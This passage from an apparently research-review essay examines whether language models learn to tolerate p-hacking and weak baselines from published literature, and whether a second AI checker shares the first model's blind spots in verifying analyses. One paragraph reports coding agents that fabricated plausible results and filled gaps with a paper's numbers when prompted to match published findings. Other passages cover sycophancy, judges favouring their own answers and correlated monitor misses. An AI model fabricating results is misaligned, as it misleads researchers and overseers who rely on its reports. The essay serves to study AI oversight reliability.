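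Machine learning papers report few p-values, but there is direct evidence about their baselines. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims, or about 60 articles, relied on weak baselines. Some of the researchers may not have known of a stronger method, but a model that learned how to compare methods from these articles would still have learned mostly from unfair comparisons.

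Nobody knows what share of papers involve an undisclosed specification search, and the share surely varies by field. But the published literature used to train a model probably includes many such papers.

### Practices with a name

Models do tend to condemn questionable practices that a prompt names, as the refusals in Asher and colleagues' experiment and in *SciIntBench* show.

*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* comes closer to testing how models judge a written claim. It gave six language-model configurations 25 well-known false statements about statistical tests and asked whether each was correct. The models rejected most of them. They made more mistakes when given all 25 at once than when given one at a time, and some made none in the one-at-a-time condition. Because every statement was false, the experiment measures how often models reject false statements but not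 how often they wrongly reject true ones.

The models' explanations were worse than their labels. Responses that correctly rejected a false statement often introduced other fallacies, such as interpreting interval estimates overconfidently, relying ritually on significance thresholds, and favouring the null hypothesis. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics assessments and similarly found that several gave answers that were procedurally correct but conceptually incomplete or misleading.

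Published researchers make these mistakes too. *P values, confidence intervals, or confidence levels for hypotheses?* (2009) reports that people often take a non-significant p-value as some sort of proof that there is no effect. It also describes a study in which Coulson and colleagues tested 330 authors of published articles, many of whom interpreted confidence intervals as if they were significance tests. The training text therefore contains both the errors and the textbook corrections. The hypothesis predicts that a model will reject a listed error and then commit a similar one in its own prose, though a poor grasp of statistics would produce the same behaviour.

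### Practices without a name

The most detailed evidence on what models accept in ordinary prose comes from *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), which compared how six models treated a statistical claim when asked to review it and when asked to use it. In the "use" condition, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate, and then gave its own estimate. One source, an analyst, described a plausible method and reported statistics that were valid in some versions of the chat and impossible in others.

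For example, the analyst reported a retention rate of 75% from 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03%. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points. The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, so the reported interval is more than 50 times too narrow.

When the models reviewed this claim alone, they identified the specific flaw in at least 95% of reviews. A marketing scenario contained a subtler flaw, a p-value smaller than the experiment's design could produce, which no model identified in more than 23% of reviews. All six models also criticised every valid claim, so a checker that counted any criticism as a flag would have had a false-alarm rate of 100%.

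To measure how much the analyst influenced the estimate in the chat, Pradhan and Goley used the index

(ŷ − c)/(a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources. A model that ignores the analyst scores 0 and one that adopts the analyst's figure scores 1. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, at 0.58 and 0.48. Across all models, valid statistics gave the analyst more influence than a description of the method alone, and impossible statistics kept about 74% of that extra influence.

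The models sometimes flagged the problem but still relied on the source. In one chat, the analyst claimed 49% and the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval "suspicious" but gave the analysis significant weight and estimated 52–55%, an index of 0.82 to 0.91. OLMo 3.1, an open model, wrote that such precision might indicate p-hacking but adopted the analyst's exact figure. Opus questioned the impossible interval in 15% of the retention chats but still endorsed the source in about two thirds of them.

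By contrast, jargon from the wrong kind of analysis gave the analyst almost no extra influence. The models responded to whether the method sounded appropriate and mostly ignored whether the numbers were possible. Pradhan and Goley suggest that this comes from the training text, though they acknowledge they did not test this explanation. In published work, methodological language is a fair guide to quality, and statistics are almost always internally consistent, so the training text contains few inconsistent ones for a model to learn from.

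Unlike impossible numbers, p-hacked results are arithmetically sound, so a checker that reads the paper has less to find than these models had. The estimation task also differs from a checker's job. A checker told to review a paper is closer to the models that saw only the claim, and those models had trouble telling good claims from bad. The chat is a better guide to an AI system that summarises many papers or gives a paper an overall score without examining the statistics.

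Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that told the models which kinds of statistical flaw to look for. They conclude that prompting produced blanket scepticism, because every model that lowered its trust in impossible statistics also lowered its trust in valid ones. But their figures are more encouraging for some models, whose trust fell further for impossible statistics than for valid ones. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's index fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Opus's index fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. Qwen 32B, however, put more trust in both kinds. Writing such a checklist also requires knowing the likely flaw in advance.

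Agents that run analyses also carry out specification search when the prompt does not call it that. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) used prompts that borrowed the language of robustness checks, asking agents to try "alternative defensible approaches" and select the specification closest to the published result. The agents complied, and their accuracy at reproducing results stayed stable for Claude Code (93.4% to 94.1% of tasks) and rose for Codex (62.1% to 74.1%). When an analysis could not be completed, both agents correctly reported this under ordinary prompts, but under the new prompts they fabricated plausible results and filled the gaps with numbers from the paper. A checker that judged the agents only by agreement with the published results could have counted some of these fabrications as successes.

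Models may learn a similar split between stated and rewarded norms from peer review. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked a model what makes one paper stronger than another, without showing it any papers. It tended to name qualities such as theoretical rigour. They then gave it pairs of conference submissions with clearly different review scores and asked it to explain the differences. Its answers shifted towards storytelling and how well a paper connected with other work. Human reviewers' comments matched the model's initial criteria moderately well (a correlation of 0.49) but not its later ones (−0.14).

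Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers reward good stories without saying so. But the model worked from extended abstracts, in which a story is much easier to judge than rigour, and the model itself decided whether each explanation fitted. It was also explaining other people's scores, so the experiment can't show that the model has the same preferences.

### Differences between fields

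If models absorb research norms, their judgements should vary with the norms of the field. There is almost no evidence on this. *Trust, but Don't Verify* used three scenarios, from venture capital, marketing and public health, and detection differed greatly between them. But each scenario contained a different statistical flaw, and some flaws were harder to spot than others, so the differences are not evidence about the effect of field norms.

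The surveys make more precise tests possible. Among Italian psychologists who had never decided whether to collect more data after checking for significance, only 28% called the practice indefensible. The corresponding figure for excluding data after seeing the results was 70%. A model with psychology's norms should therefore be more lenient about extra data collection than about exclusions, even though both can raise the false-positive rate. *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution* offers a way to rank practices by acceptability in other fields. When the share of researchers who admit to a practice roughly matches their estimate of how many colleagues use it, the paper infers that the practice has become socially acceptable and that researchers may not recognise it as a problem. An experimenter could compare such rankings with models' judgements of the same practices.

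Research norms may also differ between countries. Among psychologists who admitted to excluding data after seeing the results, 70% of the Americans and 9% of the Italians said that this was defensible, while 82% of the Italians chose "possibly". The surveys were conducted in different languages and at different times, so differences in norms may not fully explain the gap.

Lee proposes a related test for medicine. It would measure how much each subfield's literature overstates success, then check whether models make larger errors predicting trial outcomes in the more biased subfields. A correlation would support the idea that models learn this bias from the literature, but it would not show whether they tolerate p-hacking.

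### Other explanations

A model might accept questionable analyses because it tends to agree with its user. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* lists this tendency, known as sycophancy, among the failures most relevant to AI-assisted research. If sycophancy were the cause, errors would favor the result the user wants. That fits the confirmatory runs in which Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis. It doesn't explain why the model that Balani and Panda told to look for positive signs usually called the inconclusive small-sample result a credible null.

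That error seems to depend heavily on instructions. The model made a factual error about the small-sample result in 1 of 30 responses with a neutral prompt, 4 when the prompt asked for complete honesty, 21 when it asked for harsh criticism, and 30 when it asked for positive signs. People often misread a non-significant result as proof of no effect, and a model that had learned to do this by default should also do it with a neutral prompt. But none of the prompts suggested this misreading, so the model may have learned it from human text and produced it only under pressure. The experiment can't distinguish that from a mistake caused by the instruction alone.

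Models may also learn questionable research norms from rewards during later training. After pretraining, developers usually adjust a model with example answers, human preferences and automatic rewards. Pradhan and Goley cite a finding that meaningless equations make research look better to non-experts. If the people who rate a model's answers are similarly impressed, the model could learn from their ratings, rather than from the literature, to trust the appearance of rigour.

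OLMo 3 allows a partial test because its developers released versions from several stages of training. Pradhan and Goley measured how much more influence valid statistics had than impossible ones at each stage. The difference in the index was 0.02 after training on example answers, 0.02 after preference training, and 0.05 and 0.06 after two rounds of reinforcement learning. The model barely distinguished impossible statistics from valid ones before preference training or reinforcement learning, and those later stages did little to help. But the earliest version tested had already been trained on example answers, so the problem could have come from those answers rather than from pretraining.

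The models may fail to check statistics because nobody asks them to, rather than because they absorbed a norm from the literature. This would explain why they catch impossible numbers in a review but overlook them in a chat. This explanation fits GPT-5.4 and Opus, which became more selective with a checklist, better than it fits the models that the checklist didn't help.

### An experiment that would separate them

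To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the text a model is trained on while keeping everything else the same. The closest existing design is in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), which studied cognitive biases such as anchoring and the framing effect. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on each model's set of example instructions and answers. They repeated the four resulting combinations with three random seeds. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

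This suggests that pretraining can leave lasting habits of judgement. But the experiment did not cover research norms, and it did not isolate the effect of the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different collections of text but rejected this as too costly.

A version of this experiment that needs less compute would continue pretraining two copies of one open model on different sets of papers, matched by field and length. One set would contain standard papers, and the other would contain Registered Reports and papers that disclose every specification. Both copies would then receive identical instruction training. They would review the same analyses, some sound and some with an undisclosed search across specifications, under neutral prompts and under prompts from a user who wants a particular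 answer.

If models absorb norms from the literature, the copy trained on standard papers should approve more of the faulty analyses, even under neutral prompts. If models mainly agree with users or follow instructions, approval should depend on the prompt rather than the training papers. Testing before and after each later stage of training would show what rewards add. A third copy, trained on standard papers without any methodological criticism, should be worse at condemning p-hacking when it is named, but about as likely to miss it when it is described in ordinary prose.

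No published experiment appears to have changed a model's training data to test whether it learns research norms from the literature, so the claim that models do is untested. Lee's other proposed experiments would put records of successful and failed clinical trials into the prompt, which would show whether such records improve a model's predictions but not where its habits came from. In chemistry, Toniato and colleagues, whom Lee cites, added failed reactions to the training data, and their model became better at predicting outcomes.

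A fair comparison would be hard to build even with open models. Registered Reports mention preregistration constantly, so a model trained on them might simply learn to flag any paper that doesn't. It would catch more hidden searches, but it would also flag honest papers that had no registered plan. The test set would need many such honest papers to show whether the model had become better at detecting hidden searches or was just flagging more papers.

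## Whether a second model shares the first one's blind spots

If language models learn from the published literature to accept questionable practices, a checker from another company may accept them too, since companies train their models on many of the same papers. An analyst agent that reviews its own work will correct the faults it recognises, so the faults that reach the checker are mostly ones the agent missed. A checker that misses the same faults adds little, even if it is good at finding errors in other work.

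### How much a second reader adds

Suppose two readers each miss a share m of all faulty analyses. If they miss them independently, both miss m². If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 when both readers miss exactly the same analyses. To see where the formula comes from, score each faulty analysis 1 if a reader misses it and 0 if not. Each reader's scores have mean m and variance m(1 − m). The share that both miss is the mean of the product of their scores, which equals the product of the means, m², plus the covariance, ρm(1 − m).

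If two readers each miss 40% of faulty analyses (m = 0.4) and their misses are independent, both miss 16%. If their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.6, both miss 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.24, or 30.4%. Adding the second reader then lowers the miss rate by 9.6 percentage points instead of 24, because the second reader misses 76% of the faulty analyses that the first one missed.

A checker's recall on a general test set can therefore be misleading. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical analysis of repeated checks, notes that a verifier can be excellent at finding random errors and still accept many of the errors typical of the generator it checks. It concludes that verifiers should be tested on that generator's errors.

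### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

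Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on the other leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect. The HELM regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their joint errors, and two models one standard deviation above average agree on about 74%.

This measure is not the same as ρ, which depends on how often two models fail on the same question, whatever wrong answers they give. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that comes closer. It has the form

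(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If the actual figure is 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. CAPA refines this by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probabilities the models assign to each answer. For two equally accurate models that give plain yes-or-no answers, CAPA equals ρ.

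Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam-style questions. The judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models also tend to resemble one another. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

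In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of models from different developers became more alike as accuracy rose. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The results are correlational and come from multiple-choice questions, but they are a bad sign for using one AI model to check another's analysis, since both are likely to be strong models.

Studies from 2026 measure ρ directly for AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had a mean correlation (ρ) of 0.39. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such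 item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Some items were ambiguous even to people, but Kohli estimated that differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent judges.

More recent models are more accurate but share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right in 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This is close to the joint-miss formula's prediction, which for m = 0.08 is a joint error rate of 4.8%, or 7.4 times the 0.64% expected from independent judges. Each model made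 only about 30 errors, so the correlation is uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68).

Using models from different companies made little difference in that experiment. The mean correlation was 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 among frontier models from different companies. By contrast, *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, found 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. A checker from another family might therefore help somewhat, but neither result suggests that its errors would be independent of the first model's.

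Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, averaging 0.07, between frontier models and small open-weight ones. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, and a weak checker may have different blind spots simply because it has so many. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

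### Judges that favour their own answers

A model may also be lenient towards work that resembles its own. This self-preference is hard to measure by comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers, because its own may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with a separate reference judgement of the same answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies leniency within model families, also stresses the need to adjust for quality.

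*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) similarly holds the answer fixed, comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give that answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The effect persisted when judges could not see who had written each answer, and showing them the names reduced it by only about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount, so using another model from the analyst agent's family as the checker may not avoid the problem.

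Self-preference is not universal, however. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges underrated their own answers relative to other judges, with bias ranging from −38% to +90%. These experiments also measured preferences between answers, and a judge could rank its own answer too highly and still notice a serious fault in it.

### Planted errors in code and documents

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model finds different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works (Python modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song's procedure planted five errors in each. Claude and GPT-5.4 then each reviewed the works in new sessions. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT found 64. These counts include 35 errors that both models found. Neither model found the other 65.

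These counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses. Together the models found 56.7% of the errors; they would have found 64% if their misses had been independent. Two Claude reviews found only 42.7%, but two GPT reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 works where all the reviews succeeded, the GPT pair found 52.4% and the mixed pair 56.6%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude.

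The measurements are also rough. A program matched each finding to the planted errors, partly by Korean keywords, although most of the Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. The number of errors Claude found ranged from 29 to 56 across three runs.

### Eight readings of general-purpose code

The preprint *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports larger tests of cross-company auditing. It studies CrossAudit, a system that requires the auditing model to come from a different company than the model that wrote the work. CrossAudit also uses ordinary programs to check, for example, whether reported numbers match their sources, but the two studies of code measure only what the auditing model flags. An AI agent designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction, and no human rated the findings.

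For the study of general-purpose code, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to 540 short Python problems with access to only some of the tests for each. A program counted as defective if it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and as correct if it passed both. Two rounds produced 110 defective programs, and Dong drew 150 of the correct ones for comparison. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each program eight times along with its specification and visible tests. It flagged a program if at least one reading found a fault serious enough to block it.

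The auditor flagged 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading and 30.0% across eight. If every defective program had the same 10.7% chance of being flagged at each reading, independently of the other readings, eight readings would have flagged 1 − 0.893⁸, or 60%. The readings overlapped much more than that, as one would expect if this model notices some defects far more easily than others. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, so the auditor had not reached a clear limit.

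*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes the same problem with juries made of repeated votes from one model. On one benchmark, predictions that treated the votes as independent missed the jury's actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Allowing for correlation between votes reduced the median error to 0.8 points.

Repeated reading also produces more false alarms. After eight readings, CrossAudit had flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Recall rose by about 1.7 points for each extra percentage point of false alarms. Pooling 20 readings from three models raised recall to 48.2% and the false-alarm rate to 36.0%.

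The instructions had an even larger effect. After Dong added a rule telling the auditor to "find what the visible tests do not cover", eight readings by the same model flagged 60.9% of defective programs and 36.7% of correct ones, roughly double the rates without the rule.

### Scientific code and the wording of the task

The second study used SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems from 16 scientific subfields into steps, each with numerical tests written by scientists. Haiku wrote the code for every step three times. Dong kept 81 programs that failed their tests and 150 that passed. Dong included a failing program only if another attempt at the same step had passed, which excluded steps that might be impossible. The auditors saw the problem, the step and the code, but not the tests.

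The task text first presented the whole research problem as the work to audit. Over eight readings, Terra flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones. Some of its objections to correct programs were that a single step did not solve the whole problem, which was true but not a defect. Dong then rewrote the task text to name the step's function as the deliverable and moved the larger problem to the end as context, leaving the programs unchanged. With the new text, Terra flagged 72.8% of defective programs and 36.0% of correct ones. The drop for defective programs was not significant in a test that allowed for several programs coming from the same problem.

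With the rewritten task, a single reading flagged 61.7% of defective programs and 19.8% of correct ones. Extra readings catch more defects but also flag more correct programs. If one program in five were defective, the share of flagged programs that are defective would fall from 44% after one reading to 34% after eight.

Some of the labels may be wrong too. An expert audit by Hu and colleagues, which Dong cites, found contradictory instructions in SciCode and tests that reject correct solutions. A flag on a program that passes its tests can also be correct, since the tests may be too weak to expose a real fault.

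### A different vendor or a different model?

In both studies, Dong also used auditors from Anthropic, the company behind Haiku. The table shows the share of programs each auditor flagged over eight readings. An auditor can grade a finding as blocking or advisory, and only blocking findings count unless otherwise noted.

| Code and rule | Auditor | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
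|---|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| General, any finding counts | GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| General, any finding counts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | 34.0% |
| Scientific, whole problem | GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific, whole problem | Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 41% | 27.3% |
| Scientific, single step | GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.8% | 36.0% |
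| Scientific, single step | Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 26% | 18.0% |

Under the main rule, the auditor from another company had much higher recall every time. On general code it led Sonnet by 26.4 percentage points, and on scientific code it led Haiku by 46.9 points under both versions of the task. The experiments can't establish that models overlook faults in their own company's work, though these results might suggest it.

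On general code, Sonnet differed from Terra mostly in how readily it blocked a program. Sonnet blocked fewer defective programs, but it reported problems in many of the ones it didn't block and graded those problems as advisory. When any finding counted as a flag, Sonnet flagged far more defective programs than Terra, and both auditors were about 1.8 times as likely to flag a defective program as a correct one.

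CrossAudit also sampled the two models differently. It ran Sonnet at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, while Terra's answers varied. Sonnet's later readings could therefore find little that the first had missed. Between the first reading and the eighth, Sonnet gained 3.0 percentage points and Terra gained 19.3. After one reading, the gap between them was only 10.1 points.

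The gap between the models is harder to dismiss in the scientific study. Haiku ran with its default sampling there, although through a different tool that added some text of its own. A single reading by Terra had a similar false-alarm rate to eight readings by Haiku (19.8% and 18.0%) but more than twice the recall. Dong did not plan a comparison at equal false-alarm rates, but the figures suggest that how readily each model flags problems does not explain the whole gap.

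Even so, Haiku may simply be a weaker auditor. Suppose a GPT auditor catches 60% of defects and a Claude auditor catches 30%, regardless of which model wrote the code. An experiment that uses only code written by Claude would show a 30-point advantage for the GPT auditor, even though none of that advantage comes from avoiding shared blind spots.

To isolate the effect, researchers would need to test the auditors on work from both companies' models and find that each does relatively worse on work from its own company's models. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, has a suitable design. Every model checks wrong answers from every model without being told their source, and the analysis adjusts for how readily each checker accepts answers and how hard each generator's errors are to detect. Researchers would also need to match the auditors' sampling and false-alarm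 rates. Even then, a model might accept its own errors because of their style rather than because of the gap in knowledge that produced them.

### From code defects to specification searches

CrossAudit's recall figures are weak evidence of how many hidden specification searches an AI checker would catch. A suitable test can expose a defective program because the program does something wrong, but after a specification search, the final program may do exactly what the report describes. No published study appears to have measured ρ for such searches.

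The lessons about measurement still apply. Eight readings of a report by the same checker are not eight independent opinions. The wording of the task could matter just as much for specification searches. Asking a checker to "review this analysis" invites comments on whether each choice is reasonable, while asking whether the results influenced the choice of sample tells it which fault to look for. But more specific instructions might also produce more false alarms, as with Dong's added rule.

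The strongest parallel concerns missing information. In the general-code study, the three models missed 57 of the 110 defective programs in all 20 readings. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of those 57, the specification did not determine the behaviour the hidden test required. They judged this after the results were in, and one of them was the agent that ran the study. But if they were right, the models often missed the same defects because the text they were given lacked the information needed to detect them.

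Missing information can make two unrelated checkers look as if they share a blind spot. Suppose that 30 of every 100 hidden searches leave no trace in the finished paper, and that each checker independently misses 10 of the other 70. Each misses 40 in total. Both miss the 30 untraceable searches and, on average, 1.4 of the rest, for a joint miss rate of 31.4%. The correlation between their misses is 0.64, although the checkers have nothing in common except the paper they read. Replacing one of them with a model from another company would not expose those 30 searches, but giving either checker the run record might expose some of them.

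## What a checker can and cannot see in the finished paper

One agent ran 20 specifications of the job-training analysis and reported the one with p = 0.03. Suppose a second agent, working from the same survey file, planned that specification in advance, ran nothing else and got the same result. The two agents could write identical reports, with the same sample, the same reason for each control variable and the same coefficient. No reader, human or machine, could tell from the text which agent had run 19 other specifications and left them out.

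### A limit on recall

A checker that sees only the text has to treat identical texts alike. If it flags 30% of the reports that hide a search but read the same as honest ones, it will also flag 30% of those honest reports. On such papers, its recall equals its false-alarm rate. A more capable model has the same limit, because the information it would need is not in the paper.

Recall can rise above the false-alarm rate only through papers in which the search left some sign. Suppose half of all hidden searches leave a sign that never appears in honest papers, and the checker catches every one of them. The other half read like honest papers, so the checker flags them at its false-alarm rate, f. Its recall is then

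0.5 + 0.5f

If half of all hidden searches leave a sign in the paper, a checker can at best catch all of that half. The other half look the same as honest papers, so the checker flags them at the same rate. If it flags 5% of honest papers, it will catch 52.5% of the papers with hidden searches. To catch 80%, it would have to flag 60% of honest papers. The figure of one half is only an illustration, because nobody appears to have measured how many hidden searches leave a sign.

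A significant result is some evidence of a search, because searching makes a significant finding more likely. But this applies equally to every paper with a significant result, so a checker that relied on it would be acting on a belief about how common searches are. It would flag the honest agent's report as well as the report from the agent that searched.

### Signs of a search

Some papers contain signs of a search through analyses for a favorable result. Each sign also has innocent explanations, so it is useful only to the extent that it is more common after such a search than in honest work.

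An odd exclusion is one such sign. The job-training report might keep only people aged 23 to 41, a range that needs more explanation than cut-offs at round numbers or ones that earlier studies used. An odd exclusion is still weak evidence, because honest researchers make unusual choices too, as the range of cut-offs for slow reaction times in psychology papers shows.

A checker can learn more from an unexplained subgroup when the paper omits the full-sample result. If a paper reports a wage effect for women under 30 and never mentions the full sample, the agent either skipped the most obvious analysis or ran it and left it out.

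In machine learning, the equivalent is a missing comparison, such as a test against the strongest existing method or results on most of a benchmark's datasets. To notice the omission, a checker has to know which comparisons a sound paper would include, and a model trained on a literature full of weak comparisons may not have learned this.

A mismatch with a public plan is the strongest of these signs, because the authors can't adjust the plan to fit the result. If a preregistration names monthly wages as the main outcome, and the paper reports hourly wages without mentioning the switch, the checker has found an undisclosed change. The mismatch doesn't show whether the results prompted the switch, since analysts often depart from their plans for harmless reasons. But the checker can quote both the plan and the paper when asking about it.

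Apart from the mismatch with a plan, these signs mostly reveal careless searches. An agent that considers only conventional samples and controls can still pick one of dozens of specifications to report because of its result, and that specification will look ordinary.

### Statcheck and p-curve

Researchers built statistical tools to screen papers long before language models could read them. Statcheck, a program by Nuijten and colleagues, tests whether the numbers in a reported result agree. It looks for text that gives a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value, recomputes the p-value from the other numbers, and reports any mismatch (Schmidt, 2016, *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*). In one of Schmidt's own papers, it found F(1, 7) = 3.74 reported with p = 0.035, when those numbers give p = 0.094.

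Statcheck catches copying errors, but a paper with a hidden search may contain none. The job-training report passes because its p-value of 0.03 matches its test statistic. Statcheck can even favour the less honest of two reports, because it can't handle corrected p-values. Suppose an agent discloses all twenty specifications and applies the standard Bonferroni correction, multiplying its p-value by 20. It reports p = 0.60 next to a test statistic that on its own gives 0.03. Statcheck flags the mismatch, but it would pass the report if the agent hid the other nineteen specifications and reported p = 0.03.

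Schmidt's own paper had a similar problem. Its p-values were corrected for a possible violation of a test assumption, but it gave the original degrees of freedom, as was customary. Statcheck read 86 of the paper's 98 tests and flagged 18. Schmidt counted 4 real errors and 14 false alarms among them. Schmidt had a stake in the count, since statcheck's results on this paper had appeared on a public website, but Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of statcheck. Using validation data that they later published, Schmidt calculated that statcheck flagged 52% of the inconsistent results and that 60% of its flags were right.

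P-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in 2014, tests whether a set of significant results contains evidence of a real effect. Like Head and colleagues' study, it looks for three patterns in the significant p-values from many studies. The p-values are spread evenly if there is no effect, are more common near 0 if there is one, and cluster just below 0.05 if analysts kept adjusting their analyses until the results crossed that threshold.

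These shapes appear only across many results. A single paper may contribute one p-value, and the same value can arise in several ways. The table shows where a significant p-value would fall in four simple cases, assuming that separate tests are independent and that the real effect is large enough for half of all studies to detect it.

| How the significant p-value arose | Chance that it is below 0.025 | Chance that it is between 0.04 and 0.05 |
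|---|---|---|
| One test, no effect | 50% | 20% |
| Search that stops at the first significant test, no effect | 50% | 20% |
| Best of twenty tests, no effect | 62% | 13% |
| One test, real effect | 78% | 7% |

Not every search for a significant result makes a p-value just under the threshold more likely. Among significant results, reporting the best of twenty tests makes such a value less likely than one honest test of an effect that doesn't exist, because it shifts p-values towards zero, as a real effect would. P-values cluster just below 0.05 when the search moves in small steps, such as adding a few participants at a time until the result is significant. A p-value of 0.048 is therefore a reason to doubt the finding, but only weak evidence that anyone searched for it.

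A paper with several studies gives a checker more evidence. Suppose it reports five independent studies, all with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. Among sets of five significant results, all five would fall in that range about 0.01% of the time if they came from honest tests of the real effect in the table, and 1% of the time if they came from honest tests of no effect. So the five results probably didn't all come from honest tests of a real effect. But an agent that reports one main estimate doesn't provide this kind of evidence.

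### Errors that are in the text

Language models can read a paper's whole argument, and researchers usually test them as reviewers by planting errors in real papers. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 identify the central claims of machine-learning papers and rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model then looked for each error, and the researchers discarded the errors it found, leaving 713 paper-error pairs.

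Five models then read the altered papers, and each could return up to ten suspect passages in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, with the error among its ten passages in 39.1% of cases and among its top three in 19.2%. These figures are low partly because filters had removed the easy errors, leaving only 7% of those GPT-5 wrote and 39% of those Gemini wrote. GPT-5 found 30.9% of its own surviving errors and 44.0% of Gemini's, so the result depends heavily on how the errors were chosen.

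Newer models have scored higher on less strictly filtered errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and concerned mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61.3% of them in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which runs code and retrieves the cited papers, found 70.6% and 76.7%.

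Other reviewers did much worse on the same papers. Given a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 12% of the errors in astrophysics and 11% in machine learning. Two small open models trained on peer reviews found under 3% in either field. Instructions mattered as much as they did in Dong's studies of code. In astrophysics, Claude Code found 28.8% of the errors with the one-sentence prompt and 61.0% with the detailed one. It had the same tools both times, but wrote scripts to check the papers' numbers only when given the detailed prompt.

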